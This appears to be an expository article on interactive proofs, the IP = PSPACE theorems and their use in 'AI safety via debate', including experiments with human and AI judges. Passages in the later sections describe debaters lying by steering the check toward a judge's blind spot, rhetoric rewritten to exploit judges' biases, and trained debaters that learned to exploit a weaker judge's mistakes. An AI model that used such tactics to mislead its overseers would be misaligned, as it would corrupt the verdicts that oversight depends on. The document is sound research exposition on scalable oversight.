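# Interactive Proof Systems and AI Safety via Debate

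## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a verifier with little computing power checks a claim made by an untrusted and far more powerful prover. Two groups of computer scientists independently introduced the idea in 1985. By 1992 theorists had worked out exactly which claims a verifier can check this way, and the range was far wider than the early results had suggested.

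Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied the idea to supervising AI models whose work people cannot check unaided. In the best-known proposal, AI safety via debate, two models act as provers by arguing for opposing answers, and a person acts as the verifier by judging between them. How much of the mathematics still applies depends on what the theorems assume about the verifier and the provers.

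### Written proofs

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length n of the input. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is no larger than some fixed power of n. Theorists roughly treat the problems in P as the feasible ones.

For many other problems, nobody knows a feasible method, yet a yes-answer is easy to confirm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose an engineer has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. NP is the class of problems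 whose yes-answers can be checked efficiently. Whenever the answer is yes, some string of polynomial length (a certificate) passes a polynomial-time check, and whenever the answer is no, every string fails it. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes NP as a proof system with two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover may spend exponential time finding a certificate, but the verifier must be able to check it in polynomial time.

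With this kind of proof, it is easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. The prover can show that a large group of mutual friends exists by naming its members. The obvious way to show that none exists is to list every possible group and show that each one fails, but that list is exponentially long, and nobody knows how to shorten it in general.

### What questions and coin tosses add

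Goldwasser and colleagues compared a certificate to a proof "written down in a book", whose author has to answer every possible question in advance. They wanted to capture proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener may interrupt with questions. This interaction adds nothing if the verifier chooses its questions by a fixed rule, because the prover can work out all of them beforehand and write down the whole conversation as a certificate. The verifier therefore tosses coins to make its questions unpredictable.

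The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic. This is easy to see in such small graphs. For large graphs, the relabelling is a short certificate that two graphs are isomorphic, but theorists in the 1980s knew of no short certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic.

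Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for the opposite claim, that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, shuffled copies of the two look exactly alike, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a one-in-two chance of answering correctly. The chance that a prover defending a false claim answers correctly in all of 20 independent rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

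The verifier asks questions that only a prover who can tell the graphs apart can answer reliably. It never learns how to tell them apart itself, but it can check the prover's answers because it chose the correct ones.

Two conditions make such a conversation a proof system. Completeness requires that when the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness requires that when the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does, even if the prover has studied the protocol and departs from it in the cleverest way available. In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) require both error probabilities to fall below 1/n^k for every constant k once the input length n is large enough. They point out that the verifier need not know the prover's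 program and has to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

The exact thresholds matter little. If the verifier accepts true claims at least two-thirds of the time and false ones at most one-third, running the protocol 250 times with fresh coin flips and taking the majority verdict brings the probability of either error below one in a million. The definition is also asymmetric, because it requires that a prover can convince the verifier of a true claim but not that anyone can convince it that a false claim is false.

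The class of problems with interactive proofs is called IP. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave an example about squares in modular arithmetic, which was already known to be in NP. Among the numbers that share no factor with 15, only 1 and 4 are remainders of squares on division by 15, so 2 is a "non-residue". To test this claim, the verifier secretly picks a number, say 7, and flips a coin to decide whether to send its square (49, which leaves 4) or twice its square (98, which leaves 8). The prover must say which it was. If 2 were a square, both kinds of message would be squares and the prover would have to guess.

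The factors of the modulus already served as a short certificate for such claims. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to know how much a proof reveals besides the truth of the claim, and they defined zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal essentially nothing else and became central to cryptography. The debate proposals in AI safety draw on the paper's other contribution, the interactive proof itself.

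### Secret coins and public coins

In both examples the verifier must hide its coin tosses, because a prover that saw them could work out the answer from them. László Babai's 1985 paper "Trading Group Theory for Randomness" introduced a version without secrecy. Merlin, the all-powerful but untrusted prover, sees every coin toss made by King Arthur, the verifier. Arthur's messages consist only of the results of his tosses.

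In a fuller account of the system, Babai and Moran (1988) explain that Babai wanted the smallest extension of NP that would include certain problems about matrix groups, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to capture the widest class of claims that anyone could verify efficiently. Babai and Moran also note that a reader can recheck a written proof a century later, but people will be persuaded by the record of a conversation with Merlin only if they believe that Arthur's coin tosses were random and that Merlin did not know them in advance.

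Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved, in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, that hiding the coins does not extend the range of claims that can be proved to a verifier. Their conversion to public coins adds at most two moves to the conversation. It replaces the secret coins with a question about the size of a set. In the graph example, the set contains every graph that the verifier might have sent. If the two original graphs have n points and no internal symmetries, each has n! shuffled copies, so the set has 2 × n! members if the originals are not isomorphic and only n! if they are. Graphs with symmetries need a correction to the count. Merlin can therefore show that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that the set is large. Arthur openly picks a random rule that assigns graphs to many slots, then picks one slot at random. Merlin must produce a graph from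 the set that lands in that slot, together with the relabelling that shows it belongs to the set. He can do so roughly twice as often when the set is twice as big, so Arthur can distinguish the two cases with near-certainty by repeating the test.

According to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, the conversion slows the honest prover down by more than any polynomial factor. This slowdown is a serious problem for a real machine, though not for a prover with unlimited computing power.

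In 1988 interactive proofs still looked like a modest extension of NP. Babai had shown that any fixed number of moves beyond two adds no power, and Babai and Moran noted that every natural problem then known to have an Arthur-Merlin proof had one with just two. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that two-move proofs could not verify the "no" answers for every NP problem unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes built on NP, collapsed to a low level, which few theorists expected. Nobody knew what a long conversation could do. Fortnow, who wrote his doctoral thesis on interactive proofs in 1989, recalls in *Open No More* (2026) that nobody knew then whether questioning several provers gave any more power than questioning one.

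### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the breakthrough protocol in 1990. It lets a verifier check how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. That number may be zero, so the verifier can also check that a formula has no solution, a claim for which no short written proof is known in general.

A verifier that checks a count by repeatedly splitting it and picking a random half will rarely catch a false one. For example, the formula "x or y", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), is satisfied by three of the four assignments. A prover could try to justify the number 3 by splitting it into one satisfying assignment where x = 0 and two where x = 1, and the verifier could pick one half at random and ask for it to be split again. But a prover that overstates the total can confine the lie to one half at every split. With n variables, the verifier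 catches the lie only if it picks the false half every time, which has probability 1 in 2^n.

The remedy is to turn the formula into a polynomial, so that it has values at points other than 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The example turns into g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. All arithmetic takes place modulo a prime, here 101, so that only the remainders 0 to 100 occur. The claim to check is

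g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 3.

The prover first adds up over y alone, leaving x as an unknown X, and sends the resulting polynomial. An honest prover sends g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + (X + 1 − X) = X + 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the claimed total of 3. It then picks one of the 101 points at random, say 40, where the polynomial equals 41, and asks the prover to prove that g(40,0) + g(40,1) = 41, which is a sum of two terms instead of the original four.

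A prover that claims 4 cannot send the true line, X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and the verifier would reject it. The prover must send a different line whose values add up to 4, such as 2X + 1. The verifier also rejects any polynomial of higher degree, since it could agree with X + 1 at many points. Two different lines cross at most once, and these two cross at X = 0, so unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover now has a new false claim to defend.

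| Step | Prover claiming 3 | Prover claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at the random point 40 | 41 | 81 (the truth is 41) |
| Second polynomial | 40 − 39Y | 40 + Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 40 + 41 = 81 |
| Its value at the random point 7 | 70 | 47 |
| g(40, 7), which the verifier works out alone | 70 | 70 |
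| Verdict | accept | reject |

The verifier looks at the formula only in the last step, when it evaluates it once. A lying prover goes undetected only if one of the two random points falls where its line crosses the true one, which happens with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

In general, with n variables, degree at most d in each and a prime p, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. This error is tiny because p must exceed 2^n to keep the count from wrapping around modulo p. For a formula with 100 variables, each appearing at most 100 times, counting the solutions directly means going through 2^100 assignments. The verifier instead runs 100 rounds, reads about a hundred coefficients in each, and accepts a false count with probability below 1 in 10^26. The honest prover still has to compute the full sum. The verifier sends only random points and keeps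 no secrets, so sum-check is also an Arthur-Merlin protocol.

### Quantified formulas and Shamir's theorem

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. The class is large because memory can be reused. It contains all of NP, since a machine can try every certificate in turn and store only the current one. It also contains the problem of deciding which player can force a win in a game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves, because a machine can explore every line of play while storing only the current one.

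The standard hard problem for PSPACE is to decide whether a quantified formula is true. Such a formula puts "for all" or "there is" in front of each variable. "For all x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is true, because y can be the opposite of x. "There is a y such that for all x exactly one of them is true" is false, because the same y would have to work for both values of x. Alternating quantifiers work like a game between two players who set the variables in turn. Every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into a question of this form, so an interactive proof for quantified formulas gives one for the whole class.

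Adi Shamir found that proof within weeks of the counting result and published the full paper in 1992. His proof also turns the quantifiers into arithmetic. "For all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the result of combining them by the rule for "or". The prover claims that the whole expression equals 1, and the two parties remove the quantifiers one at a time, as in sum-check.

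The new obstacle is that multiplication can double a polynomial's degree, while addition doesn't raise it. After n quantifiers the degree may reach 2^n, making the polynomial too long for the prover to write down or the verifier to read. Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula first. A simplification by Alexander Shen, now the usual textbook version, adds steps that lower the degree. The formula's truth depends only on the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, so these steps can replace any polynomial p(X) with the straight line through p(0) and p(1).

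The formula about x and y shows how this goes. "Exactly one of x and y" becomes g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). Applying "there is a y" gives h(X) = X² − X + 1, which already has degree 2, although g(X,0) = X and g(X,1) = 1 − X have degree 1. Flattening replaces h by the constant 1, and "for all x" then gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the formula is true. The verifier takes these steps in reverse:

1. The prover sends the flattened polynomial, 1. The verifier checks that 1 × 1 = 1 and picks a random point, say 5, where the value is 1.
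2. The prover sends the unflattened h(X) = X² − X + 1. The verifier checks that the line through h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 1 has the value 1 at 5. It picks a new random point, say 9, where h is 73.
3. The prover sends g(9, Y) = 72Y² − 89Y + 9. The verifier combines its values at 0 and 1, which are 9 and −8, by the "or" rule: 9 − 8 + 72 = 73, as required.
4. The verifier picks a last random point for Y, say 2. The prover's polynomial gives 119, or 18 modulo 101, and the verifier confirms this from g itself.

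As before, a false claim fails because at every step the liar must send a wrong polynomial of low degree, which agrees with the right one at only a few points. A formula of length n needs on the order of n² steps, and a prime somewhat above n^4 limits the liar's chance of success to about 1/n. A larger prime can make that chance arbitrarily small.

So every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse is easier, and theorists had known it for years. A machine with polynomial memory can compute the highest acceptance probability that any prover can reach by going through every possible conversation, averaging over the verifier's coins and taking the best reply at each of the prover's turns. Together these results give IP = PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund credit the combined work of Lund and his co-authors and Shamir with revealing a power that nobody had recognised until then.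 Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes those months as a time of fast progress and fierce competition conducted by e-mail.

The proof requires the verifier to have the formula written out, which bears directly on human judgement. In the last step, the verifier evaluates g at a point such as (40, 7), where the original formula has no meaning because 40 is neither true nor false. It can do this only by rewriting each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula as arithmetic. Suppose instead that the verifier had a black box that reported only whether a given assignment satisfied the formula. The box could not give the value at (40, 7), and reconstructing that value could take the box's answers for all 2^n assignments of 0s and 1s. The theorem itself, not just this proof, fails for some black boxes, or oracles, that the prover and verifier share.

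### How far apart the two parties are

The theorem is interesting only if PSPACE contains problems the verifier could not solve alone. Almost every theorist believes it does, but nobody has proved it. Babai and Moran remarked in 1988 that the classes between NP and PSPACE could not be shown to differ without also separating P from PSPACE. As of early December 2026, nobody has separated P from PSPACE, even though AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn.

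The most relevant new result is that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026. It shows that the permanent, a function of a matrix that is as hard to compute as counting the solutions of an NP problem, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The result limits only algebraic computation, not ordinary programs that work on bits, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it is still unknown whether such counting problems have polynomial-time algorithms. So no one has ruled out that the verifier in the sum-check protocol could compute the prover's sum by itself.

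AI systems at the two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard NP problem takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96. A proof of P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, but Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity on 3 December, does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". P ≠ PSPACE is the weaker statement and could be proved first.

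The soundness of the sum-check protocol does not depend on whether P equals PSPACE. The bound on a lying prover's chance of convincing the verifier comes from counting the points at which two different polynomials can agree.

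## The 2018 debate proposal and its two competing provers

Sum-check and Shamir's protocol let a verifier check a single prover by turning the claim into polynomials. Debate covers the same class of problems with a simpler method. It adds a second prover who tries to defeat the first, and the verifier only has to settle the last point on which they disagree.

### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A single model can play both sides and improve by competing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, it can answer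 questions without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after any of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A complete answer would weigh every fact about every destination. The possible arguments and replies form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the winner on that path would also have won if the judge had gone through the whole tree.

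The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the setting. If the claim holds, they hope that honesty will be the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone.

The rules differ from those of a debating club. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, and they may give the same answer. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. Without that rule, the debate would have to cover every branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues admit, however, that judges may find the rule hard to follow when the surviving points are more moving.

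### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that gives a yes-or-no verdict, to see how much debate could achieve. Each statement added to the debate adds a quantifier to the kind of question H can settle.

| Statements | Question settled about q | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is H(q) true? | P | Imitating human answers |
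| 1 | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true? | NP | Rewarding answers that people approve |
| 2 | Is there an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for all y? | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round game |
| A fixed number n | The same with n alternating quantifiers | Level n of the hierarchy | n-round game |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same with polynomially many quantifiers | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

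The last row is the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into the question of whether a quantified formula is true. Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses a value for each "there is" variable, while Bob argues that it is false and chooses a value for each "for all" variable, in the order in which the variables appear. The judge puts these values into the formula and checks whether it is true, which takes polynomial time.

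In the formula "for all x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", Bob picks x first, and Alice wins whatever he picks by choosing the opposite value for y. In "there is a y such that for all x exactly one of them is true", Alice has to pick first, so Bob copies her value and wins. In general, a formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, because that is what the alternating quantifiers mean.

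The converse also holds, since a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any game of polynomial length.

This proof is much shorter than Shamir's, and its judge needs no randomness and makes no errors. But debate has a weaker form of soundness. The verifier in an interactive proof rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, while the judge in a debate is only guaranteed to reject Alice's false claim if Bob plays well. If Bob colludes with her or cannot find the right reply, the judge may accept the claim.

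### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are up to some number. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half where her figure is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way.

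| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

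A verifier who faced Alice alone and picked halves at random would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the number 15. Sum-check avoids this problem by using polynomials, but in a debate Bob knows where the lie is. In a debate about numbers up to 2^100, the judge follows 100 splits, checks 100 additions and tests one number.

Bob can do his part only if he knows the true count in every range. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among n-bit numbers takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. This running time doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

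### Where the theorem comes from

Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy with complexity theory but do not derive it from interactive proofs. They do not cite Goldwasser, Micali, Rackoff, Babai or Shamir. They cite Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* for the step from PSPACE to quantified formulas.

A closer precursor is *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines with two kinds of branching step. At an "existential" step the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" step only if all of them do. They proved that these machines solve, in polynomial time, exactly the problems in PSPACE. If Alice chooses at existential steps and Bob at universal steps, a run of the machine is a debate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity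 Classes*, credit the 1981 paper with characterising PSPACE by two-player games of polynomial length in which both players see every move.

Complexity theorists began using the word "debate" in the 1990s. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) described a voter too busy to hear more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that if the candidates use the right format, a verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE with high probability by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript. They proved this to show that certain problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly.

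Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short*, also set two powerful provers against each other before a weak verifier. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, they showed that one simultaneous turn each is enough for PSPACE, and that polynomially many turns are enough for every problem solvable in exponential time. Their games can go beyond PSPACE because the provers do not see each other's exchanges with the verifier.

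Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the link between debate and interactive proofs explicit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They cite Shamir's theorem as one of the celebrated results on how a limited verifier can judge a far more powerful prover, and explain why it cannot be applied directly to human judgement.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Shamir's method needs a formula that can be rewritten as arithmetic. A person can judge whether a paragraph is misleading, but nobody can write that judgement as a formula. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2023 model therefore treats human judgement as an oracle.

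With some oracles, a single prover is not enough. Suppose a prover claims that the oracle answers "no" to every string of n bits, but it answers "yes" to one of the 2^n strings. The verifier can query only polynomially many strings and will almost certainly miss the exception, while the lying prover can say exactly what an honest prover would say if there were no exception. In a debate, Bob names the exception and the judge queries the oracle on that string.

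*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) compares debates with interactive proofs when every party can query the same oracle. If the oracle is chosen at random, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. But if the verifier can read the whole debate, debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE for every oracle, as long as the queries fit into polynomial memory. DEBATE = PSPACE therefore relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE. The proof for quantified formulas still works with an oracle because Alice and Bob choose the variables as before, and the judge queries the oracle when the formula calls for it.

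In 2025 Irving turned this into a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. He had not defined precisely what counts as a non-relativizing result, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativizing methods are often stronger. He limited the rule to settings where the verifier is something like a person, and said that single-prover protocols may work with a stronger verifier. He also said that relativizing is not sufficient, because an oracle shared by all parties represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the models, which may have hunches that they cannot justify step by step.

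### How much the judge has to read

A judge who can settle any problem in PSPACE may still have to read a very long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read by counting the bits of the input and transcript that the judge must inspect. It shows that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

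The method shifts work from the judge to the debaters. The judge's checking procedure is represented as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value at every gate. If she has cheated, some gate's value does not follow from its two inputs, and Bob gives the address of that gate. The judge reads the address, the gate's two inputs and its output, then checks whether the output is correct. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits.

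Brown-Cohen and Irving's team found that a debate needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and it is close to the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Their general bound grows with the size of the checking circuit, so a circuit with a billion gates needs up to 33 queries and one with a trillion needs up to 43.

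The result is otherwise highly idealised. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, the transcript can be enormously long, and the judge never makes a mistake. It also assumes that everyone knows the judge's circuit, which the oracle model was meant to avoid. The 2026 paper lists debaters with limited power, opaque judges and questions about human values among its open problems.

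An older theorem suggests a limit to this saving. Russell and Sundaram also proved that, with a random oracle, debates no longer cover all of PSPACE if the verifier may read only some fixed power of n bits. In their counterexample, the question for the oracle is longer than the part of the debate that the verifier may read. Similarly, someone who asks a person whether a contract clause is fair must at least show that person the clause. The 2023 model allows for this by letting the verifier's time grow with the length of a single query, while keeping the number of queries small.

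### When the judge is wrong

Because a single final check settles the debate, an error there can decide the outcome. Suppose the judge can correctly test every number up to 100 except 91, which is 7 × 13 but which the judge mistakes for a prime. Alice can claim that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and at every split assign the extra one to the half containing 91. Bob can only follow the false count to 91, where the judge rules for Alice. She wins even though the judge is right about the other 99 numbers, because she controls which number is checked.

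Irving and colleagues knew that their theorem assumed a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. They worried most about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob's best reply may depend on premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know they are true. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They were also unsure whether people could check a logical step full of terms they didn't understand, or follow a debate of 100 statements if they could hold only three in mind at once.

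Models in 2018 could not debate in natural language, so the paper's one experiment used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. Given six bright pixels picked at random, it recognised 59.4 per cent of digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing three pixels each, and the classifier chose between the two named digits. The honest player could beat all nine possible lies on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the classifier recognised 48.2 per cent of digits from random pixels, and the honest player could beat every lie on 85.2 per cent of the images.

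The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so they came close to the strong play that the theorem assumes. With random pixels, the judge had made many kinds of mistakes, but its remaining errors in debate came mostly from accepting false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark spot that ruled out an 8, and the liar could exploit this.

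*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction between random and systematic error in its treatment of human judges. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent trained through debate that does research inside an AI company. One of the case's main assumptions, "good human input", is that people, or models standing in for them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually receive. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but systematic ones will not, because the debaters learn to exploit them. They propose measuring human error in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They concede that the results may not carry over to other subjects and that nobody knows how low the error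 must be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

Two experiments published in October 2026 tested human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate can overcome a false belief. They picked ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well and arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general idea. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. With weighted voting among several judges, close to what Irving and colleagues had suggested, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

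The second prover therefore helped, and judges could overcome belief bias. But random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so these judges were still far less reliable than the verifier in the theorem. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 70.1 per cent accuracy for people who read a debate and 78.5 per cent for AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people.

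Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway judges away from the evidence. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. They aimed to move verdicts towards that side whether it was right or wrong. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect.

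This is good evidence that people are swayed by presentation, but weaker evidence against debate as Irving and colleagues designed it. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, which made finding an effect more likely. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The claim about refuting lies concerns whether an opponent can expose such a trick and whether the judge then discounts it.

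Neither experiment trained its debaters to win, so neither shows how much a trained model would exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that did train debaters, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

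## Debate between models with limited computing power

Unlike the debaters in the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE, AI models have limited computing power. If Alice miscounts the primes in a large range, Bob may lack the computing power to find which half of the range contains the error, so Alice can win even though Bob has a winning reply in theory. Giving both debaters equal computing power doesn't solve this, because inventing a false argument can take far less computation than refuting it.

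Later work has therefore looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without working much harder than a dishonest one.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates between people in which dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are four. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob disputes the lower half, and 5 and 7 if he disputes the upper half. Either list is defensible because "between" can include the endpoints. The debate follows only one half, so the judge never sees her count 5 twice.

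Cross-examination prevents this. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of her, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. The copy was saved before Bob chose which half to dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to his choice. Either Alice has settled the meaning in advance, and Bob can attack the half where her count is wrong, or her copies contradict each other and he can show this to the judge. With a language model, the organisers only need to run the same model again without the later messages.

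Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination raises the power of debate between unlimited debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a machine can check in exponential time. Such a certificate may be exponentially long, so Alice can't write it out. Bob and the judge ask separate copies of her for single entries. No copy knows what the others were asked, so their answers can agree only if they come from one fixed certificate. Bob then points to the few entries that break a rule. But Alice still has to know an exponentially long certificate, and Bob has to find the flaw in it.

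### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited how much an honest debater has to compute. In their doubly-efficient debates, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier far less. The term "doubly efficient" comes from earlier work on proofs with a single prover. The honest debater, Alice if the claim is true and Bob if it is false, must win with probability above one half against every possible opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

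The claim is about the outcome of a step-by-step procedure, such as instructions for checking a long contract. Some steps are mechanical, and others need human judgement, such as whether a clause is misleading. Alice writes out every step, predicting what a person would say wherever judgement is needed. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, as in the later method for checking a circuit gate by gate. If the step needs judgement, the verifier asks a person. Alice wins if the disputed step is correct.

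If Alice has carried out the procedure correctly, Bob has no faulty step to name. If her result is false, Bob can run the procedure himself and name the first step where her record differs from his. This takes about as much computation as the procedure itself.

Theorem 5.3 of the 2023 paper bounds the time and the number of human judgements that a debate needs. For a procedure of T steps whose questions to a person are at most l bits long, the honest debater needs time O(T log T), the verifier needs time O(l log T), and the number of human judgements is O(1), which means it doesn't grow with T. The O notation leaves out fixed multipliers. The factor log T is again the number of bits needed to name one step. Only the verifier's questions count as human judgements, because the debaters predict the answers from what they learned in training.

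The verifier can be this quick because cross-examination, as defined here, also lets it read selected parts of the record. Without cross-examination, Alice can state what the procedure's memory contains at the halfway point, Bob can choose which half to dispute, and they can repeat this until one step remains. The verifier's running time then grows with the procedure's memory use.

### When people disagree

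Theorem 5.3 treats human judgement as fixed, but two people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also give a version in which each question has some probability of being answered "yes". Alice states this probability at every step. She and Bob jointly produce a random number that neither can control, and this number decides the answer used in the rest of the procedure.

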